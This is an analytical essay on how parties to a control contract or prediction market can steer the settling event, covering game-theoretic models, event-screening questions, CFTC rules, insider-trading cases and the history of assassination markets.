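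In an application of the theorem, Kartik and colleagues consider a sender who can falsify what he knows but loses something by doing so. Better outside evidence gives him less reason to falsify, because the audience will use it to correct much of the false impression. This would restrain Ana if the contract let Ben recover control when later evidence contradicted the pilot. If the handover is permanent, later evidence can't reduce what she gains by faking the pilot.

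### Where the argument about shared goals runs out

The derivation still allows a contract to be useful when the loser would agree with the result. Ana can promise to accept a failed pilot, but Ben may doubt she will once it has failed. Staff and donors may also need to know in advance who will decide. These are modest reasons for a contract, but they apply where the temptation to steer the event is weakest, so a drafter should welcome such cases.

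The trustees may also differ in how easily evidence persuades them. Suppose a failure would convince Ana but a success would not convince Ben. The contract then matters mainly when it makes Ben give up control after a success, and Ben is the only one with a reason to steer the event. A safeguard aimed equally at both would be partly wasted.

A more troubling limit is that the calculation assumed Ana's push would rescue failures at random, when in practice she may be able to see why the pilot is failing. If a flood has closed the site, she can reason that the failure would be no evidence about her plan, and rescue the pilot with a clear conscience. She can have this motive even if a typical failure would persuade her, because she interferes only when she thinks the result would mislead. She will sometimes be right, but a person who wants to win can find a similar excuse for almost any failure,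 and Ben cannot easily check her reasoning.

The derivation also assumes that the trustees agree on what the pilot proves. A forum post, *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?*, describes specialists who want the same thing but cannot follow one another's expertise. Each side may sincerely think the other has misread the evidence and be tempted to impose its own approach. If Ana and Ben were like that, a result Ben considered decisive might barely change Ana's view, and her stake would stay close to 40.

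Finally, a trustee who fears the result may prevent it from arriving. *Endogenous Experimentation in Organizations* (Gieczewski and Kosterina, 2018) models members who share an objective but have different priors about a risky policy. They have less incentive to experiment because an experiment may change who controls the organization. However, members can also join and leave, which encourages experimentation, and for a wide range of parameters the organization experiments too much. Ana may find it easier to postpone the pilot than to fake it, and a contract with no deadline would let her do so.

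### When bettors choose their own stakes

The contract fixed how much the trustees had at stake, but in a market people choose their own stakes, and that choice affects how hard they try to steer the event. Ottaviani and Sørensen model this with employees who bet on a project.

A contract in their market costs p and pays 1 if the project succeeds. Each trader has a prior probability and some private information, and all the traders would draw the same conclusion from any given piece of information. Each can also push the project's chances by an amount m, which is positive if the trader helps and negative if the trader hinders. A push costs the same in either direction, and each further bit costs more than the last. If trader i starts from a prior qᵢ, the trader's final belief πᵢ satisfies

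log[πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)] = log[qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)] + evidence + sum of all the pushes.

The left side is the trader's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. The evidence term combines everyone's private information. Each push adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, so it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as in the example of Ana's push from 0.8 to 0.9.

The traders dislike risk, and trader i's aversion to it, Aᵢ, does not change with wealth. The market then behaves as if it had a prior q of its own. The log-odds of q are the average of the traders' log-odds, weighted by their tolerance for risk, 1/Aᵢ. The price is the probability that somebody with this prior would reach after allowing for the evidence and the pushes. Trader i's net holding is

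(1 / Aᵢ) × { log[qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)] − log[q / (1 − q)] }.

Traders therefore bet in proportion to the gap between their beliefs and the market price. Their efforts to influence the outcome move each trader's belief and the price together, so these efforts drop out of the formula and traders take the same positions as they would if nobody could interfere.

Ottaviani and Sørensen then prove that each trader steers toward their own bet. A trader helps the project if and only if they hold a net bet on its success. How hard they push depends on how far their belief is from the price. Their condition simplifies to

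marginal cost of the push = (πᵢ − p) / Aᵢ.

Suppose two traders have the trustees' probabilities of success, 0.8 and 0.3, as their priors, are equally averse to risk, and have no private information. The market prior averages their log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their odds, 4 and 3/7. That mean is about 1.31, so the market prior is about 0.57. The optimist buys and the pessimist sells the same number of contracts. Before either tries to influence the event, the optimist's belief is 0.23 above the price and the pessimist's is 0.27 below it, so the pessimist has the stronger reason to steer.

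The pessimist steers harder because a belief of 0.3 is closer to one half than a belief of 0.8, and the same push in log-odds changes a probability more when it is closer to one half. A small push changes the probability by 0.21 per unit near 0.3, but by only 0.16 per unit near 0.8. Ana and Ben's contract has the same asymmetry even though its stakes are fixed. At the margin, a unit of push is worth 40 × 0.21 = 8.4 to Ben and 40 × 0.16 = 6.4 to Ana.

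With two equally risk-averse traders, the net push is always toward a price of one half. It lowers the chances of a project that the market expects to succeed and raises the chances of one it expects to fail. The traders' efforts cancel out completely only when the price is one half, as it would be with priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and no other information. The net push never moves the price past one half, so it cannot completely overturn the evidence. A firm that opens a market on a promising project could still make the project slightly less likely to succeed.

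Suppose both traders have a risk aversion of 1 and a push of m costs m²/2. The optimist then pushes the log-odds up by 0.24 and the pessimist pushes them down by 0.27. Roughly 94% of this effort is wasted because the pushes cancel out, and the remaining downward push of 0.03 moves the price from 0.567 to 0.560. A manager who watched only the price would see almost no sign of these efforts, so a steady price is poor evidence that nobody is steering the event.

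Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that traders take the market price as given, even though the traders know that their efforts to steer the event affect everyone's beliefs. They call this assumption "perhaps unrealistic." Interpreting the price as a probability also depends on the special form of risk aversion they assume. They did not measure how much steering happens in real firms or calculate whether opening the market is worthwhile. The exact figures therefore matter less than the direction of the incentives.

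In the model, each trader pays only for their own pushes, whereas under a control contract Ana and Ben each suffer from what the other spends. The model's traders also choose their stakes, so the people who disagree most with the market hold the largest positions. If the trustees could raise their stakes at will too, the pair who stood to gain most from the contract would also have the strongest reasons to spoil it.

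### When the people who decide the event can profit together

People who jointly decide an event may gain more by steering it toward the same outcome than by betting on opposite sides and working against each other. In *Trading on a Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das (2016) study this using a two-stage game.

In the first stage, a sponsor opens a market with a starting price of 1/2. Two traders have each received a private signal, 0 or 1, about the quality of something, such as a course instructor. Each can move the price once, in turn. Afterward, each trader receives the score of the price he set minus the score of the price before it, under a proper scoring rule. The first trader knows the probability that the second will not turn up.

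In the second stage, both traders vote 0 or 1, and the result is the average of their votes, which can be 0, 1/2 or 1. If the second trader stayed out of the market, he votes according to his signal. Anyone who did trade chooses his vote to profit from his trades.

The first trader's trade reveals her vote. If she has raised the price, she earns more when the average vote is higher, so she votes 1 whatever her signal was. The second trader infers her vote from the price. His own vote can make the average either 1 or 1/2, and he moves the price to exactly the value he chooses.

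Under the quadratic scoring rule, the second trader's profit is the square of the distance he moves the price. If the first trader has raised it to 0.75, he earns 0.25², or 1/16, whether he moves it up to 1 or back to 1/2. He earns more by voting with her if the price is between 1/2 and 0.75, and more by voting against her if it is higher. She can therefore secure his vote by stopping at 0.75 and leaving him some of the profit, since in equilibrium he votes with her when he is indifferent. Together they take 1/4 from the sponsor, and she gets three quarters of it. Under the logarithmic rule, the critical price is 0.8 and she gets about 68%. The same reasoning applies in reverse if she lowers the price.

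Chakraborty and Das find two types of equilibrium:

- If the second trader is likely enough to trade, the first stops at the critical price and, if he does trade, they vote the same way. His signal has no effect on the result, and her price reveals only which way she thought his signal was more likely to point.
- If he is unlikely enough to trade, she sets the price equal to her real expectation of the average vote. As long as her signal tells her something about his, an observer can work out her signal from the price, even if she does not vote honestly herself.

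Uncertainty about who takes part can therefore force a strategic trader to reveal what she knows, but only if the other decider is very unlikely to trade. Under the quadratic rule, suppose the first trader thinks there is a 75% chance that the second has a signal of 1. If he were certain not to trade, she would vote 1 and set the price at 0.875, halfway between her vote of 1 and his expected vote of 0.75. But that is above the critical price, so if he did trade, he would vote against her. By stopping at 0.75, she earns less if he doesn't trade but avoids that risk. She prefers the informative price of 0.875 only if the chance that he doesn't trade is above about 95%.

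Chakraborty and Das call the collusive region "high participation", but in this example a 10% chance that the second trader participates is enough to reach it. Across the three scoring rules they plot, the crossover lies between a 0% and a 20% chance of participation. A sponsor therefore cannot expect honest prices just because many of the people who decide the event will probably not bet on it.

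The final price does not help detect the collusion, because in both types of equilibrium the second trader moves it to the exact result whenever he takes part. The market then has a perfect forecasting record, even if its prices contain almost no information about the instructor. A drafter should not treat accurate past forecasts as proof that an event is hard to steer, since bettors who control an event can forecast it very well.

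The perfect record depends on the two traders being the only voters. Chakraborty and Das sketch an extension in which other people vote honestly and do not trade. The two traders can then no longer fix the result, so the second sets the price at his expectation of the result, and his vote may depend on his own signal. Chakraborty and Das still expect to find two types of equilibrium. Adding traders who cannot vote changes little if they trade before or after both of the original traders.

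Collusion is profitable in this game because the sponsor funds the winnings. In a contract between Ana and Ben alone, any share of control that one gains comes from the other, so they have nobody else's stake to divide, and the main danger is that they push the event in opposite directions. But if a third trustee, Carla, joins the contract and bets against the event, Ana could offer Ben part of Carla's share for helping to bring the event about, or at least for not resisting it. Side bets can also give Ben a reason to cooperate, because he may win more on them than he loses under the contract. The 40 units in his steering threshold would then be wrong, and Ana cannot correct the figure unless she knows what other bets he holds.

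## Choosing an event that no party can move cheaply

Ana cannot see every bet Ben holds, so she cannot be sure how much he would gain by moving the settling event. She can find out much more about the event itself. If moving it far is impossible or very expensive for anyone, even a party with a large hidden stake has little reason to try.

### Five questions about a candidate event

A drafter can screen an event by asking:

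1. Who can change it?
2. By how much can each of them change its probability?
3. What would that cost them?
4. Would the other party notice?
5. Could one person settle it with a single act?

The drafter should go through the list twice, once for causing the event and once for preventing it. The answers often differ. For example, it is easier to cancel a meeting than to get everyone to attend.

People who aren't betting on an event may still be able to change it. Macey and Enriques recount that in November 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches so that other people could win bets on their speed and outcome. A rule that only stopped players from betting would not have prevented the alleged scheme. Ana's list should also include her staff, her friends and anyone else she could ask for a favor. For some events it has to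 include strangers, because many people could take down a website or delay a flight.

Making an event depend on more people reduces each person's influence over it, but more slowly than one might expect. Suppose a pilot in a single village has an even chance of success, and a trustee can guarantee the result there. That trustee can move the probability by 0.5. Now suppose the pilot covers 41 villages, each with an independent, even chance of improving, and succeeds if at least 21 improve. Guaranteeing that one village improves matters only if the other 40 split evenly, which happens about 12.5% of the time, and in half of those cases the village would have improved anyway. The trustee can therefore move the probability by about 0.06, an eighth as much as before, even though there are 41 times as many villages. A trustee who could guarantee improvement in seven villages would raise the chance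 of success from 50% to about 89%. If one manager runs all the villages, including more of them gives very little protection.

When an event is somebody's own choice, that person can usually decide the outcome with little effort. George Santos, a former US congressman, traded on Kalshi in February 2026 on whether he would attend that year's State of the Union address. Producing either result would take him an evening at most. He later agreed to an order which found that he had posted misleading statements about his plans in order to move the price in his favor. It required him to give up $17,569.98, pay a penalty of $17,500 and stop trading for three years. Macey and Enriques also describe the chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange who, during an earnings call, read aloud the whole list of words that people had bet he would use, which decided all those bets in a few seconds.

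Some acts are easy to carry out and hard to notice. Pitchers throw balls instead of strikes all the time, so a deliberate one looks normal. Macey and Enriques are less worried about contracts on who will win a reality show, because a few people could rig the result, but others would probably detect it. Public betting markets have a further protection, since a large bet from a new account can draw attention before anyone has examined the event. A private contract between two trustees produces no betting activity for others to notice, so any sign of interference has to come from the event.

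Although a player's points and rebounds accumulate over a whole game, he can keep them low with a single decision to stop playing. In March 2024 Jontay Porter, a reserve for the Toronto Raptors basketball team, left a game after about three minutes, saying he felt ill. An associate had staked $80,000 to win $1.1 million on Porter's statistics falling short that night. The bet was so unusual that the sportsbook froze it and never paid. The National Basketball Association banned Porter for life, and he later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

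The drafter should normally reject an event that one person can settle with a single act, even if the other answers are reassuring. Estimates of cost and influence are guesses, and a single act gives the other party no time to notice and respond.

### Three candidates for the trustees

Suppose Ana and Ben are considering three settling events: whether the fund's largest donor renews her gift by the end of June, whether at least 21 of the 41 villages improve in a pilot of Ana's method, and whether national unemployment is above 5% in December. The costs below are invented and use the same units of good as before.

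| | Donor renews | Pilot succeeds | Unemployment above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The donor, her advisers, both trustees | Both trustees, village staff | Nobody connected with the fund |
| Size of a push | 0.3 | About 0.06 per village | None |
| Cost of a push | Ana 0.5, Ben 5 | 2 per village | Does not apply |
| Would the other notice? | Probably not | Perhaps, if one village stands out from its neighbors | Does not apply |
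| Is one act enough? | Yes | No | No |
| Value of turning a loss into a win | 40 to each | 12 to Ana, 21 to Ben | 40 to each |
| Gain from steering | Ana 11.5, Ben 7 | Ana −1.2, Ben −0.7 | None |

The donor's decision is a very poor event to bet on. Her renewal isn't evidence of whose plan is better, so each trustee still values control at 40 units after losing. Ana can win her over with a lunch and some attention, which may even be good for the fund. Ben has to put her off, even though she is the fund's largest donor. He would do it for the sake of the people the fund serves, because he calculates that he comes out 7 units ahead even after counting in full the 5 units of harm from the lost gift.

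The pilot passes the screen only because no single village matters much and the result would partly change the loser's mind, as it did with the earlier pilot. If the loser learned nothing from the result, changing one village's result would be worth 0.063 × 40 = 2.5 units, more than its cost of 2. The pilot would also fail if Ben could see which villages were about to improve and spoil one of those, because each act would then be worth twice as much to him, about 2.6 units. The trustees should therefore not see village results while the outcome is still open.

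Nobody connected with the fund can move national unemployment, so it easily meets the requirement, but it has two drawbacks. The trustees must disagree strongly about it, and they won't always have a strong disagreement about a convenient subject. The winner is also no more likely than the loser to be the better spender. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, Ana expects 92 units from the unemployment bet and Ben expects 88, compared with 97.6 and 93.6 from the pilot.

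### Bettors who knew but did not interfere

In two of the best-known recent prosecutions over prediction markets, the bettors are accused of misusing confidential information, not of changing the result in order to win. In April 2026, as Macey and Enriques report, federal prosecutors accused a US Army master sergeant of making more than $409,000 by betting with classified knowledge of a covert operation. In May, prosecutors charged a Google engineer who had allegedly made about $1.2 million from contracts on the company's unreleased list of the year's most popular searches.

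Screening an event for influence would not have caught either bet. People outside Google had no reason to worry that a bettor would change what the world had searched for, but an employee could still know the answer. Disclosure works better when a bettor has private information than when he can influence the event. If Ben reveals what he knows before the trustees sign, they may no longer disagree, but telling them that he can move the event doesn't stop him from moving it.

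It is hard to tell from betting records whether a bettor had inside knowledge of an outcome or influenced it. Macey and Enriques cite a study of Polymarket by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who looked for accounts with implausibly good records, suspicious timing and little concern about price. They identified 967 likely insiders among roughly 1.72 million accounts, responsible for about 0.2% of trading volume and 1.3% of profits. A bettor who secretly arranged outcomes would probably show the same pattern. Porter's case combined knowledge and influence, since he told bettors about his health and then left the game.

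### How US regulators treat controllable events

The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs US futures and similar contracts, has long included in one of its definitions events "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract." It also requires exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. But an exchange can list a contract by certifying that it complies, so the effect of this requirement depends largely on how the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), responds.

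CFTC staff issued an advisory letter on March 12, 2026, about the requirements for contracts that exchanges certify themselves. The agency later cited the letter when warning that overly general contract terms make it hard to assess what an exchange is listing. Private contracts have the same problem, because nobody can screen "a public figure attends a public event" without knowing which figure and which event.

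The CFTC also asked for public comments that month. Eight senators wanted it to ban contracts on sports and elections altogether, while an industry coalition argued that the law requires judging each case separately. Unions representing players in five major sports leagues asked it to ban contracts on injuries, partly because these involve personal medical information.

In June the agency proposed a rule, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which comes close to the fifth question above. It asks whether any one participant has "determinative capacity," meaning the power to decide the settlement through their own conduct. The final score of a game usually depends on many people over a long period, so the CFTC considered such contracts unlikely to be against the public interest. It took the opposite view of contracts that settle on:

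- a discrete action by a particular player or team, such as one pitch, one shot or one foul;
- a referee's decision, such as a penalty or an ejection;
- an injury to a named athlete;
- a fight between players;
- any game below college level, where leagues have weaker safeguards and less reliable data.

A single player or coach can decide the outcome of a contract on a discrete action. A contract on a referee's decisions depends on a small number of quick judgments made under pressure, and bettors might try to influence the referee. A contract on injuries rewards people for hurting an athlete, and it settles on a diagnosis that insiders could leak.

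The proposal treats individual statistics more leniently, on the grounds that no single act can determine how a player performs over a whole game and that an attempt to distort the numbers would leave a detectable pattern. Porter's early exit contradicts the first claim but gives some support to the second. The CFTC makes a similar argument about tennis and golf, where it expects a player's earlier record to expose any cheating. Macey and Enriques point out that a tennis player can throw a singles match. A drafter who borrows the CFTC's distinction should therefore ask whether one person can force the total in either direction. Counting many small actions protects a contract against someone who can change only a few of them, but not against someone who performs all of them and can stop at any time.

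Under the same proposal, concentrated knowledge counts against a contract. If only one person has any insight into an event, or only people whom the law forbids to trade on it, the CFTC doubts that the price will be informative. One of its examples is a referee's call. This concern applies even if the insider is honest, because everyone else is still guessing.

These factors apply only when a contract involves unlawful activity, gaming, terrorism, assassination or war. The proposal says that elections, legislative votes and awards generally fall outside these categories. In its example of a football match, the number of touchdowns is part of the game but the attendance is not. On that reasoning, a bet on whether a politician will attend a speech would probably escape the special review too, although the politician controls the outcome almost completely. Only the general rule against contracts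 that are easy to manipulate could then block it.

The CFTC approved a final rule on December 4, 2026. The rule defines gaming as the game itself and rejects a broader definition based on gambling, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that, as in the June proposal, a contract "involves" a listed activity only if something that happens in that activity determines the settlement. Even then, the CFTC must review whether the contract is against the public interest before prohibiting it, whereas in 2024 the agency proposed banning all such contracts automatically. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

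The rule governs what registered exchanges may list, so it does not determine which event two trustees should choose. Its categories are useful to them mainly as a list of events on which others have found it easy to cheat.

### Excluding the contract or punishing the cheat

Jonathan Macey, a law professor at Yale, and Luca Enriques argue that regulators have been worrying about the wrong people. In their view, the only valuable thing a prediction market produces is the information in its prices, and traders who know more than others improve it, whether their knowledge comes from better models or from lawful private sources. Macey and Enriques would leave such traders alone unless the traders obtained or used information in breach of a duty. They cite evidence from Gómez-Cram and colleagues that about 3% of accounts, trading mostly on public information, are responsible for much of Polymarket's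 accuracy.

Macey and Enriques want exchanges and the CFTC to refuse to list contracts they call corruption-prone, meaning those whose outcome a participant can materially influence. They base this on insurance law. Since 1774, British law has refused to enforce life insurance taken out by someone with no interest in the insured person's survival, rather than relying on catching whoever acts on the incentive such a policy creates.

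They think excluding such events loses very little, because few people need a forecast of the next foul. Their list also includes events outside sport, such as a chief executive's choice of words, an official's resignation and the color of a celebrity's outfit. They would still allow contracts that have a real use, such as those on interest-rate decisions, which a committee makes but businesses want to insure against. They concede that some cases will need individual judgment.

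The main alternative is to allow the contracts and punish the people who abuse them. Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh, whose paper Macey and Enriques cite as the rival view, would make manipulating an outcome an automatic offense and enforce the ban aggressively. They argue that the law already has ample tools to do this. Their approach would preserve the honest forecasts that exclusion would remove. For example, an official may be able to manipulate a contract on their own resignation easily, but the contract may still give everyone else useful information.

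The CFTC offers another argument against exclusion: if demand for a contract is strong, banning it from regulated exchanges may send traders to foreign or poorly supervised ones. The trades in the master sergeant's case took place on a platform not registered with the CFTC. Exclusion therefore seems likely to work best for contracts with little demand, which would also do the least harm if exchanges listed them.

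Punishment, however, works only if somebody detects the act, and the easiest events to influence are often those where the influence looks most like ordinary behavior. The sanctions also have to be large. Suppose the $17,569.98 that Santos gave up was his whole gain. With a further penalty of $17,500, someone considering the same scheme would expect to make money unless the chance of getting caught was above about 50%. The trading ban and the embarrassment are also deterrents, but embarrassment would deter an anonymous trader less.

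Exclusion is easier to justify for a control contract. An exchange can list an event and bar the few people who control it. Kalshi and Polymarket both changed their rules in early 2026 to stop candidates from betting on their own races and athletes from betting on their own leagues. Ana and Ben cannot do this, because barring either one would leave their contract with only one party. They know exactly whom to watch, which an exchange usually doesn't, but they have no surveillance department and no regulator to impose a fine. They also lose little by rejecting a bad event, since they need only one good one.

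The argument for leaving informed traders free applies less well to Ana and Ben, because it depends on a public price that benefits people who never trade. Their contract has no such price, so if Ben signs with private knowledge of the outcome, he takes control from Ana and nobody else learns anything.

### What a safe event gives up

Whoever runs the village pilot will be able to both predict and influence the result, like Chakraborty and Das's congressional staffer. Excluding every event the trustees can influence tends to exclude the events they understand, which are usually the ones that bear on whose judgment is better.

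By the trustees' own rough estimates, each loses 5.6 units by betting on the unemployment figure instead of the pilot. If they chose the pilot and each spoiled or rescued one village, they would waste 4 units between them, and the two acts would largely cancel out. On those numbers, a slightly corrupted pilot is still better than a bet on unemployment, which neither can influence. That would change if interfering used up more units but was still worthwhile, or if one trustee could fix several villages at once. A drafter should check what the parties would lose by using an event nobody can influence before insisting on one.

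Sometimes the trustees can avoid most of the trade-off by betting on evidence that strangers produce. Suppose researchers in another country, who have never heard of the fund, are testing a method like Ana's. Their trial is a weaker test than the trustees' own pilot because conditions there are different. Say the trustees agree that it has a 75% chance of succeeding if Ana's plan is better and a 35% chance if Ben's is. Ana then expects 92 units from a bet on the trial and Ben expects 88, the same as from the bet on unemployment. Their disagreement about the plans is enough to make this bet work, so they do not need an unrelated one. The loser also learns about the plans. If the trial fails, Ana's confidence in her plan falls from 90% to about 78%, and she values control at 28 units instead of 40. She would still like to have won, but she cannot influence the researchers.

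## Judging bets on deaths and attacks

A drafter who uses the five screening questions treats interference as a measurable loss. If Ben spoils one village's result, the fund loses 2 units of good and the trustees can run the pilot again. But a bettor can win some bets by killing somebody, which nobody can undo. For those bets, the drafter has to decide whether to write the contract at all.

An *assassination market* takes bets on when a particular person will die. Almost everyone who bets is guessing the date, but someone who plans to kill the person can bet on the day he intends to do it, so he is more likely to win than any other bettor. People who want the victim dead can add to the reward without hiring a killer or knowing who he is.

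### From the cypherpunks to the Pentagon

The idea of an assassination market came from the cypherpunks, a loose movement of programmers and activists who hoped in the 1990s that encryption would free people from government control. One of them, Timothy May, discussed it in a 1994 document called "The Cyphernomicon." Jim Bell then advocated such a market in "Assassination Politics," an essay from 1995 and 1996. He proposed that people contribute to a prize for predicting the death of a particular official, and that an organization pay it to whoever got the date right.

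Bell's contributors pay because they want someone dead. In an ordinary betting market, the winnings come from people who bet that the person would live, and most of them only want a small profit. This difference in motive matters when judging the people who put up the money, but it doesn't change how much the killer collects. A market can therefore add to a danger even if its sponsors opened it only to learn about that danger.

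In 2013 an anonymous enthusiast opened a website called Assassination Market, which listed Barack Obama, the central banker Ben Bernanke and the Swedish politician Beatrice Ask. All three were still alive in November 2026. According to Protos' *Kalshi uses 'death carve-out' to avoid paying out on Ali Khamenei ousting*, bets on assassinations also appeared on Augur, a cryptocurrency platform, almost as soon as it launched in 2018.

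The same worry had already ended a government project. From 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded development of the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would have forecast political developments in the Middle East. Most of the planned contracts concerned the politics of particular countries or the welfare of the United States. But a small section of the sample screens on the project's website included the assassination of Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project at a press conference, where Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism." The Pentagon announced the project's cancellation within a day.

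In *Foul Play in Information Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson reports that critics feared attackers might commit more attacks to win bets, or deliberately lose bets to mislead anyone watching the price. Hanson was defending a market he had helped design, but he set out the evidence more fully than the senators did.

### Three objections

Critics of these markets often conflate objections that need different evidence. The simplest objection is that the market pays people to commit murders they would not otherwise have committed. To support this, critics need cases in which the killer's motive was to win a bet.

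A market might also finance people who would have acted anyway. A group that plans an attack for political reasons could bet on it and spend the winnings on the next one. Trading by the attackers would be evidence of this, whatever their motive.

Many people think it is wrong to profit from a death even if nobody acts differently because of the bet. Records of murders or trades can't settle whether they are right, but comparing these bets with other ways of profiting from death can help clarify the question.

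### Whether people commit crimes to win bets

Hanson calls sabotage for trading profits "potentially very serious," but argues that betting markets should be compared with other institutions rather than with perfection. Financial markets have long offered the same opportunity. Airline shares fell on September 11, 2001, and the stock of Tylenol's maker fell in 1982 after somebody poisoned its capsules. Israeli share and currency prices respond to suicide bombings. Yet Hanson knew of nobody who had used a financial market to profit from such an act.

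The closest case he found involved Roger Duronio, a well-paid employee of the brokerage PaineWebber. In 2002 Duronio spent $20,000 on options that would gain value if the company's stock fell, then set off destructive code in a thousand of its computers. He caused $3 million of damage, but backup systems prevented data loss and the stock did not fall. The authorities soon caught him.

Hanson's explanation is that people with money and people able to commit sabotage have trouble finding each other. Share prices move for many reasons, so a single act of sabotage is a poor investment. Suppose that an attack lowers a company's stock by 1% on average, while other news typically moves it 2% either way. If those other movements follow a normal distribution, the stock will still rise about 31% of the time. An investor would need 16 such attacks, on unrelated companies, to reduce the chance of an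 overall loss to about 2%. Few people can carry out that many attacks, so the investor would have to recruit many saboteurs, any of whom might report him.

Hanson adds that little money changes hands in prediction markets, which makes it hard to profit from sabotage. He concedes that this advantage may disappear when a market covers something small enough for one person to influence, such as whether a company finishes a project on time. For such cases, he suggests limiting who can trade, letting investigators see who traded before a suspicious event, and capping what each trader could gain from harm.

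The argument from noisy prices is weaker for prediction markets than for shares. If a contract settles on whether an attack happens, the attacker does not need the stock market to react. Duronio's options were worthless because the stock held up, but he would have won a bet on whether PaineWebber's computers would fail. Prediction markets are also less thinly traded than they were. The CFTC puts 2025 trading on the ones it regulates at more than $25 billion. That is still tiny compared with the overall futures market, but an attacker only needs enough people to take the other side of one bet.

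Life insurance avoids the recruitment problem too. Hanson acknowledges that people have bought policies on others' lives intending to kill them. In 1955, John Gilbert Graham bought insurance on his mother at an airport and hid a bomb in her luggage, killing all 44 people on her flight. He also stood to inherit from her, so insurance may not have been his only motive. Hanson concludes that such schemes are possible when one person can acquire a large enough stake in something he can influence directly enough.

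In April 2017, more than a decade after Hanson's chapter appeared, a man tried to profit from an attack through the stock market. He detonated three bombs beside the bus taking the Borussia Dortmund football team to a match, injuring a player and a police officer. He had bought options that would gain value if the club's shares fell, and he left letters to make the attack look like the work of Islamists. A German court convicted him of attempted murder in 2018 and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

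The Dortmund bomber traded with borrowed money and planted the bombs himself, so the difficulty saboteurs have in finding financiers did not protect anyone. The case supports Hanson's point about detection, since the bomber's unusual trades helped investigators identify him. But a list of known cases omits crimes that passed for accidents, so it gives only a minimum number of attempts.

On this evidence, what the first objection describes does happen, though rarely in financial markets. Control contracts lack most of the features that Hanson used to explain that rarity. A contract between Ana and Ben settles directly on the event, its stake is large by design, and each of them already holds that stake, so neither needs a backer. A death that decided their bet would resemble the insurance murders more than the trades in airline options.

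The trustees' good intentions may make the moral hazard worse. Suppose that each unit of good is one life saved by the fund, and that Ana values control at 40 lives. If a single killing would turn a certain loss into a certain win, the formula for her gain from steering gives 40 − 1 = 39. Almost nobody would act on that result, and a decent person would refuse to calculate it, but neither the fund's beneficiaries nor the potential victim should have to depend on that refusal.

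### Whether betting finances attackers

The known evidence for the second objection is weaker. Some people suspected that the September 11 attackers had helped fund the attacks by trading airline options, but Hanson cites a thorough study that found nothing suspicious. Nobody linked any trades to the Tylenol poisonings. Attackers who need secrecy have good reason not to trade, because investigators can trace bets and a sudden price movement may alert the target.

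People who know about planned violence sometimes bet on it. The master sergeant whom prosecutors charged in April 2026 allegedly bet on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Protos, Israeli authorities indicted two people in February over Polymarket bets that used classified military information during the June 2025 conflict with Iran. Nothing in either case suggests that governments acted because of the bets or used the winnings. But the cases show that insiders can be tempted to bet even when the information is secret and the penalties are severe, which is some reason to think attackers could be tempted too.

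These insiders can do harm without financing an attack. A price jump shortly before a raid may warn its targets. The CFTC also worries that foreign intelligence services would have another reason to pursue officials with security clearances, because their secrets would be worth money in the market.

An attacker could instead bet *against* an attack at a chosen place to make it look safer and draw guards away. Hanson's general answer to such price manipulation is that manipulators lose money on average, which attracts better-informed traders to bet against them and can make the price more accurate than before. But even then, attackers might arrange for the market to be most wrong about the largest attacks. Hanson therefore recommends forecasting how much harm attacks will do, rather than just whether one will happen.

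His answer depends on informed people being free to trade. The CFTC points out that almost everyone with real knowledge of a planned attack is either planning it or under a duty to keep it secret. Other traders may see that a price looks wrong, but they have little basis for correcting it. Anyone else who discovers a plot ought to tell the police. Under a private contract, Ben would have a reason to delay telling them if he expected to gain control of the fund when the attack happened.

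### Whether profiting from a death is wrong in itself

The CFTC considers profiting from a person's potential assassination contrary to the public interest, whether or not the bet encourages one. Many people share that reaction, but not every form of profit from death is objectionable. An insurer that sells a pension for life makes more money if the customer dies early, and a life insurance policy pays a family when somebody dies. People accept these arrangements because they serve the customer, who has usually agreed to them, whereas a stranger's bet on a politician's death serves neither the politician nor his family.

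A bet can also change what people hope for. Someone who has bet a month's salary on a leader's death will probably be a little disappointed if the leader survives, even if he would never hurt anyone. That seems a real moral harm, though a defender of the Policy Analysis Market could reply that it is small compared with the harm of an attack that a good forecast might prevent. That reply depends on the forecasts being good, and they may not be very good if the people who know most cannot trade.

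Taken alone, this objection would rule out too many bets for a charity. Suppose Ana thinks her plan will reduce malaria deaths across a country and Ben doubts it. The number of deaths is the best evidence of who is right, and Ben will win if it stays high. If the trustees refused the bet for that reason, they would have to settle their disagreement with worse evidence, perhaps at the expense of the people they want to protect. A more useful test is whether anyone could gain by adding to the deaths.

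### Contracts on wars and leaders in 2026

By 2026, people were using ordinary commercial markets to bet large sums on violence. Protos reports that Polymarket users traded roughly half a billion dollars in contracts on when US forces would strike Iran. The previous September, the platform had hosted a multimillion-dollar market on whether a YouTuber would survive a 40-day fast in the desert.

Kalshi offered a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader before a set date. US and Israeli strikes killed him in early 2026, before the deadline, and traders expected to collect. Kalshi refused to pay them as winners because its rules excluded removal by death. OutKick's *Kalshi Owes Bettors $54 Million On Ayatollah Khamenei's Death* reports the company's stated reason, that such payments could reward a planned assassination. Kalshi reimbursed its customers at a reported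 cost of about $2.2 million. The $54 million in the headline is the amount traded, not what winners had expected to receive.

Customers sued Kalshi, arguing in a complaint quoted in Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* that everyone understood death to be the most likely way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office. Amanda Fischer, a former chief of staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, made a similar point to reporters, but also compared bets on death to insuring other people's homes, which would encourage arson. Both points seem right. Kalshi had a good reason not to reward a killing, but that didn't justify listing a contract that excluded death, and with it most of what customers were betting on.

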